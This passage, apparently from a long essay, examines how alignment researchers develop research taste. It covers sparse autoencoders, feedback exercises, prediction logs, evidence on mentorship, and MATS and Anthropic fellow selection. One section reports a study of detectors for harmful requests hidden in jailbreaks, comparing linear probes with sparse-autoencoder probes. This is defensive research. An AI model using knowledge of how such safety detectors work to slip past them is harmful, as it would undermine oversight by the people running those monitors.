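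Each side could test part of its case today. Programmes could check whether people who have done many short projects predict the results of new experiments better than others, and whether they later choose topics that outside researchers find useful. They could also compare recruits who had brilliant records in physics with those who did not. But somebody would have to judge the recruits' alignment work, and Yudkowsky thinks hardly anyone except him can, which makes his claim about outsiders almost impossible to refute. His own sense of which problems are lethal also developed without rapid feedback, so by Kahneman and Klein's standard his confidence is no evidence that he is right. His written arguments are better evidence, because other people can check them step by step.

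Neither side can yet test whether skill on present models carries over to systems that could take control from people. The essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* proposes putting off this question by first doing a great deal of the alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof, then using the results to help with the rest. Human beginners could follow the same order, although someone still has to decide which of the testable problems matter.

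### How long a verdict took: sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders show how long it can take to judge a research direction, even when each experiment is quick. They rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. Researchers hoped that each entry would represent one concept the model uses, such as deception. Nobody has a list of the concepts a real model uses, so researchers relied on substitute measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder reproduced the original activity and how few entries it needed.

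Enthusiasm for autoencoders rose in 2023. One researcher who took part in MATS that year remembers people there only just discovering the method. Nanda's team was still improving it in early 2024, and later said the hope had been that, with a little extra work, autoencoders would make models very easy to interpret.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) then made the comparison with simpler tools mentioned earlier, using the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones hidden inside jailbreaks. One detector, a linear probe, looked for a single pattern across all of the model's activity at one layer. The other used only a few entries from an autoencoder's list. The team expected this sparse detector to do better on unfamiliar requests because it had less room to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

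The result was the opposite. The team trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. The linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. The sparse detector did nearly as well on familiar requests once it used five or more entries, but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The team suspected that the autoencoders had seen too little chat data and trained them further on real chat responses, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

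The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples, such as a bracket at the end of a prompt. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could catch such flaws too. They also tried autoencoder-based detectors where data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and again found no advantage over good simple methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall being "initially tricked by promising results", which vanished whenever they looked hard for a strong simple alternative. They had wanted the autoencoders to perform better, which makes their negative result more credible. However, Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

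Smith and colleagues thought their own experiment was not enough to justify a change of direction. They also considered other groups' failures at steering models and at removing knowledge from them, and the shortage of convincing successes after so much work. They made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment", but expected the method to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

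Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the test was fair, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might have lost. The experiment also relied on the assumption that a detector generalises better when it uses only a few meaningful concepts, and Marks thinks this assumption may be wrong. He would prefer a test in which people look at the concepts and choose which ones the detector may use. Nanda replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind, and that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, finding uses for them "should not be this hard".

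The decision therefore came about two years after the enthusiasm began, and it was provisional. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that more work would fix. A year later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three found only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers who spent 2024 improving reconstruction were getting fast, regular feedback, but it was a poor guide to whether their methods found the true features.

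The verdict could have come sooner. Linear probes already existed in 2023, and the MATS researcher recalls finding then that they were very good at classification. The result got little attention and ended up as one figure in a larger paper. The decisive comparison needed a few thousand prompts, so a team could have run it much earlier if it had thought the question worth asking. Instead, a researcher who joined the enthusiasm in 2023 waited two years for one lesson about choosing a direction, and experts still disagree about what the lesson was.

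### Exercises that give quicker feedback

Because the real outcome of research takes so long to arrive, researchers have suggested ways to practise with proxy feedback. In the best-known exercise, from Olah's *Research Taste Exercises*, a researcher lists ideas and a mentor they respect rates each from 1 to 10. The researcher thinks about the ratings they disagree with, then discusses those ideas with the mentor.

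Nanda recommends predicting a mentor's answer, and the reasons for it, before asking any question of this kind. If the researcher expects an 8 and the mentor gives a 3, the mentor probably knows something the researcher doesn't, perhaps that another group tried the idea last year and it failed. The researcher then restates the mentor's reasoning in their own words and asks what is missing. Nanda calls this one of his most effective ways of learning from people.

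A researcher can become very good at this exercise by copying a mentor's mistakes. Olah quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who thinks that most of his errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work came from ideas they had dismissed. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since many people must also have ignored their mentors and been wrong.

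Olah's second exercise uses real results. People who brainstorm seriously have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, and other researchers will eventually test some of the rest. The researcher writes down in advance how well they expect each idea to work, then watches for papers that try it. This requires no experiments of their own, but published papers make ideas look better than they are. If other groups try 20 of the researcher's ideas and half work, but the groups publish nine of the ten successes and only two of the ten failures, the researcher sees a success rate of 82% instead of 50%. Asking people what they have recently given up on would reduce the bias.

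Reviewing finished work is useful mainly for working out why it succeeded or failed. Nanda suggests keeping a research log and asking, after each stage of a project, whether the result came from luck, execution or judgement. If a project failed because of a software bug, the failure is no reason to distrust the original idea.

Klein devised a version to use before the work starts, called a premortem. The team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. They read out their reasons, beginning with the leader, which makes it easier for others to express doubts. Someone planning to work on sparse autoencoders in 2023 might have written that a linear probe turned out to work just as well. Olah recommends that researchers already committed to a direction take a week or two every year or two to list the most promising alternatives, and ask which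 they would choose if they were starting again.

Another exercise is to study recordings of research, as basketball players study recordings of matches. Jacob Steinhardt's *Film Study for Research* compares researchers to professional players who hope to keep improving just by playing. Researchers have fewer recordings to study, since published papers leave out most of the false starts, but Nanda has posted videos of himself doing research. A student could pause a video before each decision, write down what they would do next, and compare that with what Nanda does. They could also read only a paper's introduction, design an experiment, and then compare it with the one in the paper.

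A two-hour video shows many tactical decisions but not whether the topic was worth choosing. To learn how to choose topics, Olah suggests reading the history of science and interviewing researchers about how they pick problems. The research on nurses suggests asking about specific cases in these interviews. "Why did you drop that project in March?" will probably reveal more than "What makes a good project?", because experts often can't describe the cues they use until someone takes them through an example.

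### Keeping a prediction log

A prediction log makes several of these exercises measurable. The researcher writes down a probability for each prediction and scores it when the answer arrives. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The log below is invented.

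| Prediction | Probability | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector will get 90% of new prompts right | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Retraining will remove the unwanted behaviour | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| The effect will appear in a second model | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The strange result is a bug | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| A simple method will match the new one | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| The mentor will prefer experiment B | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
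| Another team will build on this work within two years | 60% | Not yet known | – |

The six scored predictions average 0.24, barely better than answering 50% every time. Nearly half of the total comes from one mistake, underestimating the simple method. If that mistake recurs, the researcher has a specific habit to change, which is more useful than knowing only that their judgement is mediocre.

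It takes many predictions to show that someone has improved. Single scores in this log have a standard deviation of about 0.26. If the average fell from 0.24 over one set of 100 predictions to 0.20 over the next, the difference would be about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The researcher could also lower the average by choosing easier things to predict.

A researcher who makes ten predictions a week about experiments will have 100 after ten weeks, but one who makes three a year about whole projects would need 33 years. A log of predictions can therefore measure progress in tactical taste, but for strategic taste it mainly stops researchers from misremembering what they expected.

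### How many opinions equal one finished project?

Olah's case for proxy feedback is that a researcher can get so much more of it that its lower quality matters less. A simple model shows when this works. Let a mentor's rating of an idea have a correlation of 0.3 with the idea's true value, and let the result of a finished project have a correlation of 0.8. If *k* people rate the same idea and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their average rating and the truth is

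correlation = √(*k* × 0.3² / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.3²))

With 18 independent ratings this comes to 0.8, so together they are worth as much as one finished project. If a mentor can rate ten ideas in an hour, the ratings take less than two hours of mentors' time in total, while the project might take six months.

Both correlations are made up, but 0.3 is not unreasonable. If two people's ratings each correlate at 0.3 with the truth and their errors are unrelated, their ratings would correlate at 0.09 with each other, which is the level of agreement that Baig and colleagues' results imply for alignment researchers before discussion. The 0.8 is probably too high, since people still disagree so much about sparse autoencoders after years of finished projects.

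The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes errors are unrelated. Mentors in the same field read the same papers and share many enthusiasms. The table shows the correlation between the average rating and the truth when all the ratings share part of their error variance.

| Number of ratings | No shared error | 20% shared | 50% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
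| 18 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

If a fifth of the error is shared, the correlation can never exceed 0.58, however many people give ratings. If more than about 6% is shared, no number of opinions can be as informative as one finished project.

Having a single mentor is worse, because the mentor's bias affects every rating. For example, a mentor in 2023 who loved sparse autoencoders might have given every proposal about them two extra points. A student who collected this mentor's ratings on 200 different ideas would learn to predict the ratings very well but would also learn to overvalue sparse autoencoders, and more ratings would make the student more confident without correcting the bias.

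A student can reduce this risk by asking mentors from research groups that disagree, since their biases are less likely to match. The student also needs to finish a project now and then, even though this is slow, because a result can contradict an opinion that every available mentor holds. Short projects are especially useful when they test a belief that many of the student's other ideas depend on.

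### Does this kind of practice work?

Training can improve forecasts in areas where the answers arrive fairly soon. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament that randomly assigned some volunteers to a course in probabilistic reasoning lasting less than an hour. In each year, those who took the course had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than the untrained group. For the invented log above, a 10% improvement would mean a score of about 0.21 instead of 0.24. Most of the tournament's questions had answers within a year, unlike the long-term forecasts in Tetlock's earlier study, so the result is more relevant to predicting experiments than to choosing a research direction.

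The link between performance and deliberate practice, meaning structured work aimed at improving a skill, also varies by field. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, a review by Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), found that practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sports, but less than 1% in professions. The link was stronger for more predictable activities, which fits Kahneman and Klein's argument. Most of the studies were correlational, and performance is harder to measure in a profession than in chess, so practice may help professionals more than the figure suggests. Still, a researcher's strategic taste probably won't respond to practice as well as a chess player's skill does.

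Direct evidence for the research-taste exercises is much weaker. Olah thinks that his taste has improved and that some exercises like these helped him and the occasional person he mentored. But people usually improve with experience anyway, and Olah had no comparison group.

A programme could find out more by assigning the exercises to a random half of its fellows, but measuring the effect on project quality would take a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, a trial needs about 175 people in each group, or about 350 in each if mentors' ratings of quality have a reliability of 0.5. MATS had mentor ratings for only 57 to 71 fellows in each of the cohorts described earlier, so the larger trial would need about 11 cohorts. A trial that scored predictions about experiments could be much smaller, because each fellow could make dozens of predictions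 in a few months.

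## What mentors pass on

Scientists learned research taste from the people they worked for, or at least believed they did, long before anyone wrote exercises for it. The best-known evidence comes from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, who interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), she found that 48 of 92 American laureates had worked as graduate students or assistants for professors who were laureates themselves. The physicist Ernest Rutherford had mentored 11 prizewinners.

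### What laureates say they learned

Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on the same interviews. Nearly all the laureates said that finding problems mattered as much as solving them, and most thought they had acquired their sense of which problems were important during training. One recalled that the chemist he worked for had steered him towards important questions and away from "endless detail". Another learned that there is little to gain from choosing an unimportant experiment, because it is at least as hard to do as an important one.

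The laureates also picked up patience and high standards. They had watched a scientist they admired attempt something difficult, fail for a long time and eventually succeed, and Merton thinks this made them willing to wait for a good problem instead of settling for a mediocre one. The biologist Seymour Benzer said that Max Delbrück saved him from going "down the biochemical drain" by telling Benzer's wife in a letter that her husband should stop writing so many papers, which he did.

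These are memories from people who succeeded. Nobody interviewed the assistants who worked alongside them and heard the same advice but never won a prize.

Family trees of scientists can easily mislead as evidence of what mentors pass on. *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people* describes an analysis in *Nature* that found that 702 of 736 Nobel laureates belong to one connected academic family. Most other scientists belong to such a family too. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* (Chariker, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used a public database of doctoral students and their advisers. Its largest connected network included 85% of the laureates, but also 71% of everyone else. Michele Savonarola, a fifteenth-century physician, has 13,620 academic descendants in the network, and 73 of them are laureates.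 That is about 0.5%, slightly below the 0.7% share of laureates in the whole network.

Close academic relatives are more informative. Chariker and colleagues found that Nobel laureates had more laureates among their academic ancestors, their students and their relatives within three generations than other scientists did. The clustering was stronger than in 1,000 versions of the network in which the researchers assigned the prizes at random.

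Nobel laureates would cluster around certain mentors even if mentors taught nothing, as long as the best students went to the best scientists. Zuckerman's laureates had chosen their mentors carefully, usually before either of them won a prize, and later chose their own students just as carefully. Merton reports that six universities awarded 22% of US doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of the doctorates that went to future laureates.

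### Knowledge that passes only in person

If mentors teach taste, they probably teach much of it without putting it into words. The idea that scientists have tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defines it as knowledge that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into formulas, diagrams or instructions. This includes knowledge that someone could express but hasn't. An expert may be keeping a trick secret, or may not realise that a visitor needs to hear about some step, while the visitor doesn't know to ask. The visitor may also pick up a useful habit without either of them noticing.

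In earlier research, Collins followed laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, a new design of gas laser. No scientist managed it from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had talked to someone with a working laser, and nobody succeeded when their only informant was a middleman who had never built one. Some failed even with help from a successful builder.

The later study concerns measurements of how long sapphire crystals vibrate after being struck, which is usually expressed as a "quality factor". For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow had reported figures as high as 400 million, while nobody in the West could get above about 50 million. In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they got no high reading in either place. The Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending a crystal he had left behind and reached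 only about 20 million. In June 1999 he came back with another crystal, and after a week of work together they passed 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford without him.

The Glasgow leader told Collins that the visitor would correctly predict whether a change to the apparatus would improve or spoil the reading. They spent 90 hours in the laboratory that week. The hosts therefore heard an expert's predictions and saw the results almost at once, which is close to ideal for learning tactical taste. A visitor who says that a research direction is promising can't demonstrate it by the end of the week, so Collins's cases offer support only by analogy for the idea that mentors pass on strategic taste.

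The Glasgow group also came home from Moscow convinced that the Russian results were correct, although they had never seen a high reading. They stayed convinced through months of failure, even after the visitor checked his notebooks and told them that the crystal he had left was worse than he had said. Their trust turned out to be justified, and without it they might have given up. But a student who trusts a mentor who is wrong could persist for just as long.

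### Do good mentors improve students or attract good ones?

A fair test would assign students to mentors at random, which universities don't do. Researchers have tried three substitutes, each dealing with a different part of the selection problem.

*The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. It measured success by how many students each mathematician went on to train. This is an indirect measure of research ability, but mathematicians who trained more students also tended to publish more, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences trained far more students than other mathematicians.

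The researchers compared the real family tree with random ones that kept each person's graduation date and number of students but changed who had trained whom. Mathematicians whose mentors trained fewer than three students in their careers trained 37% more students than expected. When a mentor trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

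The comparison with random trees controls for differences between periods, such as the growth of universities after the Second World War, but not for the effects of who chose whom. Prolific mentors may have given less time to their later students, but Malmgren and colleagues also suggest that ambitious students may seek out mentors who are still rising, while less ambitious students prefer established ones.

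In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to compare students of equal promise. Their data covered 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They grouped mentors who matched on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank, up to the year one member of each group won a first prize. They then looked at protégés who had graduated before that year. Since the future prizewinner had matched the others on these measures, the mentors should have attracted similar students.

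The future prizewinners' protégés were about five times as likely to win prizes as the other mentors' protégés. After adjusting for other differences, such as the protégés' citations and co-authors, Ma and colleagues estimated that they were 2.1 times as likely to win prizes and 1.4 times as likely to be elected to the National Academy. Both groups had found first jobs at universities of similar rank. For about ten years after graduation, the other mentors' protégés were cited more, with an average of 37 citations a year against 28, but the future prizewinners' protégés then overtook them.

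Ma and colleagues conclude from the slow start that future prizewinners had not attracted stronger students, which would make their comparison conservative. But students who prefer hard, important problems to quick papers would also start slowly and finish well, and they may have had that preference before they chose a mentor. Matching mentors on their public records removes selection by reputation but can't remove selection by taste, because a student with unusually good taste might recognise a future prizewinner's work as important years before a prize committee does. A prizewinning mentor can also nominate former students for prizes or draw attention to their work, which would help even those who graduated long before the mentor's prize.

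*Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* uses a similar design. It compares pairs of junior researchers with equal early output, citations and university prestige, where only one of the two wrote a paper with a top scientist in the first three years. It has a similar gap, because these measures don't show why the top scientist wanted to work with that researcher.

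### When the government removed the professors

The best evidence that teachers matter comes from the Nazi government's expulsion of Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors from German universities, beginning in 1933. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the expulsions to study 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938. By the end of 1934, the universities had lost 18% of their mathematics professors, who had produced nearly half of the profession's citation-weighted output. Göttingen, one of the two leading departments, lost ten of its 17 professors, while many other departments lost none.

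Waldinger compared changes in students' results at the departments that lost professors with changes elsewhere over the same years. He measured a department's quality by the citations to its professors' earlier papers. One standard deviation of quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%. It raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, from an average of 19%, and added 6.3 lifetime citations to an average of 11.

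This design removes the main problem with the others, because the change in faculty quality did not come from good students choosing good professors. It still assumes that strong students did not leave the damaged departments faster than weak ones, and German students of the time often moved between universities. Losing a supervisor halfway through a thesis is also harmful in itself. A few departments lost mainly their less productive professors, which helps separate the effect of disruption from that of faculty quality. Aachen, for example, lost three of its seven professors, and its average faculty quality rose. If disruption were the whole explanation, students in these departments should have done worse too.

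Waldinger measured departments, so the benefit could have come from seminars, other students or a famous professor's letters of recommendation. But the supervisor seems to have mattered, since Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that the expulsions did the most harm to students whose own supervisors were highly cited. In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of local colleagues did not affect the output of professors, who already had contacts elsewhere. People early in their careers apparently have more to gain from those around them.

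Good mentors therefore probably improve their students' careers a lot, but we don't know how much of the improvement comes from better judgement. A professor can raise a student's citations by handing them an excellent problem, without teaching them to find the next one. Waldinger counted citations to papers from the 30 years after the doctorate, so the benefit was probably more than one good thesis topic, but the benefits of a better first job could also last for decades.

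The criteria for success in this research also fit alignment badly. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022), for instance, classes scientists as dropouts if they train no students within 25 years, even if they keep publishing. An alignment researcher who joined an AI company and invented a widely used safety test could count as a dropout.

### Inheriting a mentor's mistakes

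A student who absorbs a mentor's sense of what matters also absorbs the mentor's errors, often without either of them noticing. If these errors hold students back, those who move away from their mentors' topics should do better. In the data from Ma and colleagues, protégés were more likely to win prizes if their topics differed from their mentor's, and less likely if they had written a large share of their papers with the mentor. The paper gives two different figures for the effect of joint papers, which imply that the odds of winning a prize are either 26% or 43% lower for someone who co-authored 30% of their papers with the mentor than for someone who co-authored 10%.

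Ma and colleagues infer that mentors pass on general skills, such as how to select problems, that protégés then apply to their own topics. This may be right, but part of the pattern comes from career length. Suppose two students each write five papers with their mentor. One leaves research after five more papers, and the other writes 95 more over a long career. The joint papers are half of the first student's record and a twentieth of the second's, although both students depended on their mentor equally. Topics also drift over a long career. The result is therefore better evidence that successful scientists become independent than that beginners should start out independent.

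Mentors may not be good at noticing when independence helps a protégé. Ma and colleagues cite an older study that asked 62 highly productive mentors to name their most successful protégés. The mentors overwhelmingly chose people whose careers closely resembled their own. If alignment mentors do the same, a fellow who copies the mentor's interests will get a better rating than an equally good one who doesn't. Any programme that uses mentor ratings to decide whom to extend or recommend would then reward conformity.

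Some researchers think students should ignore their mentors. Szegedy credits his best work to ideas his mentors had dismissed. He says in *Research Taste Exercises* that an idea has to be either ahead of other people's or contrary to conventional wisdom, and that the second kind takes less skill and more courage. Sergey Gorbunov goes further and advises graduate students *not* to listen to advisers or established researchers, who have their own agendas. He argues that graduate school is the only time people can fail as often as they need to. He admits that his advice also gives students a reason to ignore it.

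Olah warned Szegedy about survivorship bias, and a small example shows how strong it can be. Suppose a mentor hears 100 ideas, likes ten and dismisses 90. Three of the ten would work, and so would four of the 90. The mentor's judgement is excellent, since an approved idea is almost seven times as likely to succeed as a dismissed one. Yet a student who tried all 100 would find that most of the successes came from ideas the mentor had dismissed, and might conclude that mentors are useless. A student with time for only ten ideas should take the mentor's ten. This calculation counts all successes equally, though, and Szegedy could fairly answer that the unexpected ones are worth more.

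Olah also thinks the right amount of independence depends on the person. Many doctoral students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive. Olah warns most clearly against a compromise in which students bend their interests into something an adviser will accept. The resulting ideas are chosen because both sides can accept them, so the students learn little about their own taste or the adviser's. Olah suggests that they either move to a group that shares their interests or adopt their current group's interests for a while and try to choose well within them.

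*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) analysed 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained both as graduate students and as postdocs. Postdoctoral mentors were more important to trainees' success than graduate mentors. Trainees were also less likely to stay in academia if their two mentors were fewer than four steps apart in the academic family tree, though the link was weak. Perhaps two similar mentors teach the same things, but people who move to a distant group may also be more adventurous or in greater demand.

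### When a small field shares its mentors

Conformity harms a field more than it harms any one student. When a few people train most of the newcomers, the newcomers will tend to make the same mistakes about which directions are promising, and nobody will be working on the alternatives.

A rough calculation shows how much independent judgement a field can lose. Suppose that *n* researchers each judge a direction, and that each mentor trained *m* of them. Let the errors of two people with the same mentor have a correlation of *a*, and the errors of two people with different mentors a correlation of *b*. Their average opinion is then as reliable as that of this many fully independent people:

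independent opinions = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*a* + (*n* − *m*)*b*)

The table applies this to 100 researchers, with *a* set at 0.5 for illustration.

| How the 100 researchers trained | Mentors' groups err independently (*b* = 0) | Groups share some errors (*b* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten mentors with ten students each | 18 | 7 |
| Fifty mentors with two students each | 67 | 9 |

Recruiting more mentors helps a great deal, but only if they think independently. A programme that expanded by turning its best alumni into mentors could end up with five times as many mentors but almost no new points of view.

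Fame makes this worse. Well-known scientists tend to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, which Merton called the "Matthew effect". Fame also affects what people read. In one survey he cites, psychologists chose between 15% and 23% of the articles they read because of who had written them. In a field of several hundred people, a favourable remark from a leading mentor can reach nearly everyone, including students in other groups who were supposed to provide a second opinion.

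Sharing a mentor also has advantages. Students have methods and vocabulary in common, can check one another's work, and don't waste months on approaches the mentor already knows will fail. If the mentor is right about the direction, the field makes progress sooner. Alignment researchers have less reason than most scientists to rely on the mentor being right, since they may wait years to find out.

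### What mentors and research managers do in a fellowship

Alignment fellowships often divide the work of a traditional adviser between two people. The mentor, an active researcher, typically suggests or approves the project, meets the fellow regularly, and comments on experiments and drafts. The research manager, who works for the programme, handles most of the adviser's other duties.

Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS with a doctorate in AI, says the job is mainly talking to fellows and mentors, keeping fellows productive, discussing their next steps and helping the two groups communicate. Jeffrey Heninger, another manager, says some fellows want help with technical details, some with scheduling, and some with the emotional strain of an intensive programme. Avery Griffin, a former research manager, tried to find out in a 30-minute conversation how a fellow was really getting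 on, including what they were not saying.

Fellows estimate on average that research management lets them get 18% more done. A manager with about six fellows would then add slightly more than the output of one extra fellow. Filan finds the estimate plausible but not obviously right. It is the fellows' own guess about how much they would have done without management, so it could easily be too high or too low. One former fellow said Heninger had more than doubled their productivity. The 18% figure measures how much work fellows get done, so it isn't evidence that they chose better problems.

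Fellows are most likely to learn judgement from a mentor when the mentor makes a real decision in front of them. For example, a mentor can show strategic taste by comparing three possible projects, rejecting two and explaining why. A fellow misses this if the project was chosen before they arrived, however good it is. Mentors can teach tactical taste in the same way by guessing aloud what explains a surprising graph, and the fellow can soon check whether the guess was right.

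Mentees may get too little of this contact. An hour a week for three months comes to about 12 hours, while the Glasgow physicists spent 90 hours with their visitor in a single week, after two earlier weeks together had failed. Sitting beside a mentor for a whole day of debugging might teach more than several weekly meetings. Brian Uzzi, one of Ma's co-authors, told Kellogg Insight that he worried about remote work because mentors pass on tacit knowledge best face to face.

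A research manager who has never led a successful project is in the position of Collins's middleman, and probably can't teach a skill they don't have. But a manager talks to both the mentor and the fellow, and is well placed to notice what the mentor has forgotten to explain. If a mentor rejects an idea in one sentence and leaves the fellow puzzled, the manager can send the fellow back to ask what evidence would have changed the mentor's mind. Managers also see several mentors at work, so they can tell a fellow when another mentor would disagree. That could protect the fellow from inheriting one mentor's mistakes, unless the manager depends too much on that mentor's goodwill to mention the disagreement.

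Fellowships could also assign some fellows to mentors at random, which universities don't do. When two mentors would each be happy to take either of two fellows, and the fellows have no strong preference, the programme could draw lots. After enough such pairs, it could check whether fellows come to share their own mentor's opinions more than the other mentor's, and whether those opinions help them predict which projects will work.

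## How alignment programmes and employers choose researchers

MATS, which pairs fellows with alignment mentors, admits about 4–7% of applicants, and its fellows face another selection when they look for jobs. Selectors at every stage mostly see people working on problems that someone else chose, so strategic taste is hard to observe.

### From application to job at MATS

Applicants to the MATS programme starting in January 2027 had to finish the first stage by early September 2026. They described their background, wrote two long answers, named two referees and took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants for empirical research who passed this stage then took one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill. The coding assessment takes three to five hours.

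Next, applicants chose particular mentors, who could interview them or set their own tasks. Nanda's task is unusually demanding, taking about 12 hours of research according to MATS. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), who applied to an earlier round, recalls being asked for a research proposal by a mentor they had not applied to. They wrote it but got no offer. At the end, mentors and applicants rank one another, and a matching process decides the offers.

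The most detailed figures cover the summer 2026 programme and come from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data on a website separate from MATS's own. They appear in two of its parts, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* and *Stream–applicant matching*. The earlier MATS results on coding tests and the taste exercise come from the same analysis.

| Step in the summer 2026 selection | People |
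|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Went on to apply to particular mentors | 1,059 |
| Attracted interest from at least one mentor | 519 |
| Appeared on at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 |
| Received an offer | about 120 |
| Accepted | 108 |

Of the 108 who accepted, 40 joined the mentor or group of mentors they had ranked first.

MATS used a language model to screen applications and to score empirical applicants on research skills, technical skills and soft skills. It weighted these scores 50%, 35% and 15%, and used the composite to decide who could apply to mentors. Mentors later ranked 29% of the applicants whose composite was in the top fifth, but no more than 3% of those in any of the bottom three fifths.

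MATS also discounted research in other fields. Experience close to a mentor's work counted in full, experience in a neighbouring field at 85%, and experience in a distant field at 60%. A physicist with the top mark of 4 on everything would therefore have a composite score of 3.2. The discount reflects a doubt, shared by Nanda and Yudkowsky, that research judgement carries over between fields. To check whether 60% is right, MATS would have to find out how the physicists it rejected fared.

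The MATS programme lasts 12 weeks. Each fellow in the January 2027 group will receive $19,200, housing, food and a separate $24,000 for computing. About three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to MATS's call for summer 2026 applications. MATS also reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work on AI alignment, transparency or security, though it does not explain how it counted them.

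### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic started its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. According to a more recent posting, the programme lasts four months, and Constellation manages the applications and interviews. Anthropic says that project selection and mentor matching for its security fellows happen after they join.

Established researchers propose many of the projects that fellows can choose from, and they wrote the 93 fellowship proposals that Baig and colleagues used in TASTE. A fellow who picks from such a list shows some strategic taste, but only among projects that experienced people already thought worth offering.

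Anthropic can hire its own fellows, so the programme also serves as a long job trial. Anthropic reported in one posting that more than 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received full-time offers. In a more recent posting it gave a range of 25–50%, so at least one cohort probably fell well below the earlier figure. An offer is more informative than an interview because it comes from people who have watched the fellow work for months. But it also depends on how many jobs the company has and whether the fellow suits its current projects.

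### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and other experts about the people the field needed. The resulting report, by yams, Jones and colleagues, sorts alignment staff into three types.

Connectors link theory to experiments and start new research directions. They choose experiments based on their own theoretical picture of the problem, and may need a long time to build that picture before they produce anything useful. The report's examples include Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger.

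Iterators, of whom Ethan Perez is the main example, run experiments quickly and learn from each result what to try next. Beginners may work on something simply because they have heard it is useful, but become more discerning with experience.

Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most valuable as managers and communicators. They run projects, look after people and help a researcher with stronger taste get more done.

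Iterators can have good taste as well as speed, so taste is not unique to Connectors. The report classes both Nanda and Olah, who have written extensively about choosing problems, as Iterators. It also warns that few people fit one type exactly, and that the types become harder to tell apart as researchers gain experience.

Employers mostly wanted Iterators. Safety teams at large AI companies had long lists of experiments and needed people to run them. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more, because they had grown too large for their founders to manage everyone. Hardly anyone wanted more Connectors. In a comment on the report, its lead author summed up many of the answers as wanting 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. One interviewee, asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, said the ideas would have to be really good, because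 many such people had bad ideas.

The three types also differ in how easily selectors can spot them. yams and colleagues suggest that if two postdocs have spent equally long in academia and published papers of the same quality, the one with many more papers is the better Iterator. Management experience is a good sign of an Amplifier. A few interviewees trusted intelligence tests or coding scores to identify Connectors, but the most common view was that identifying them takes extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks.

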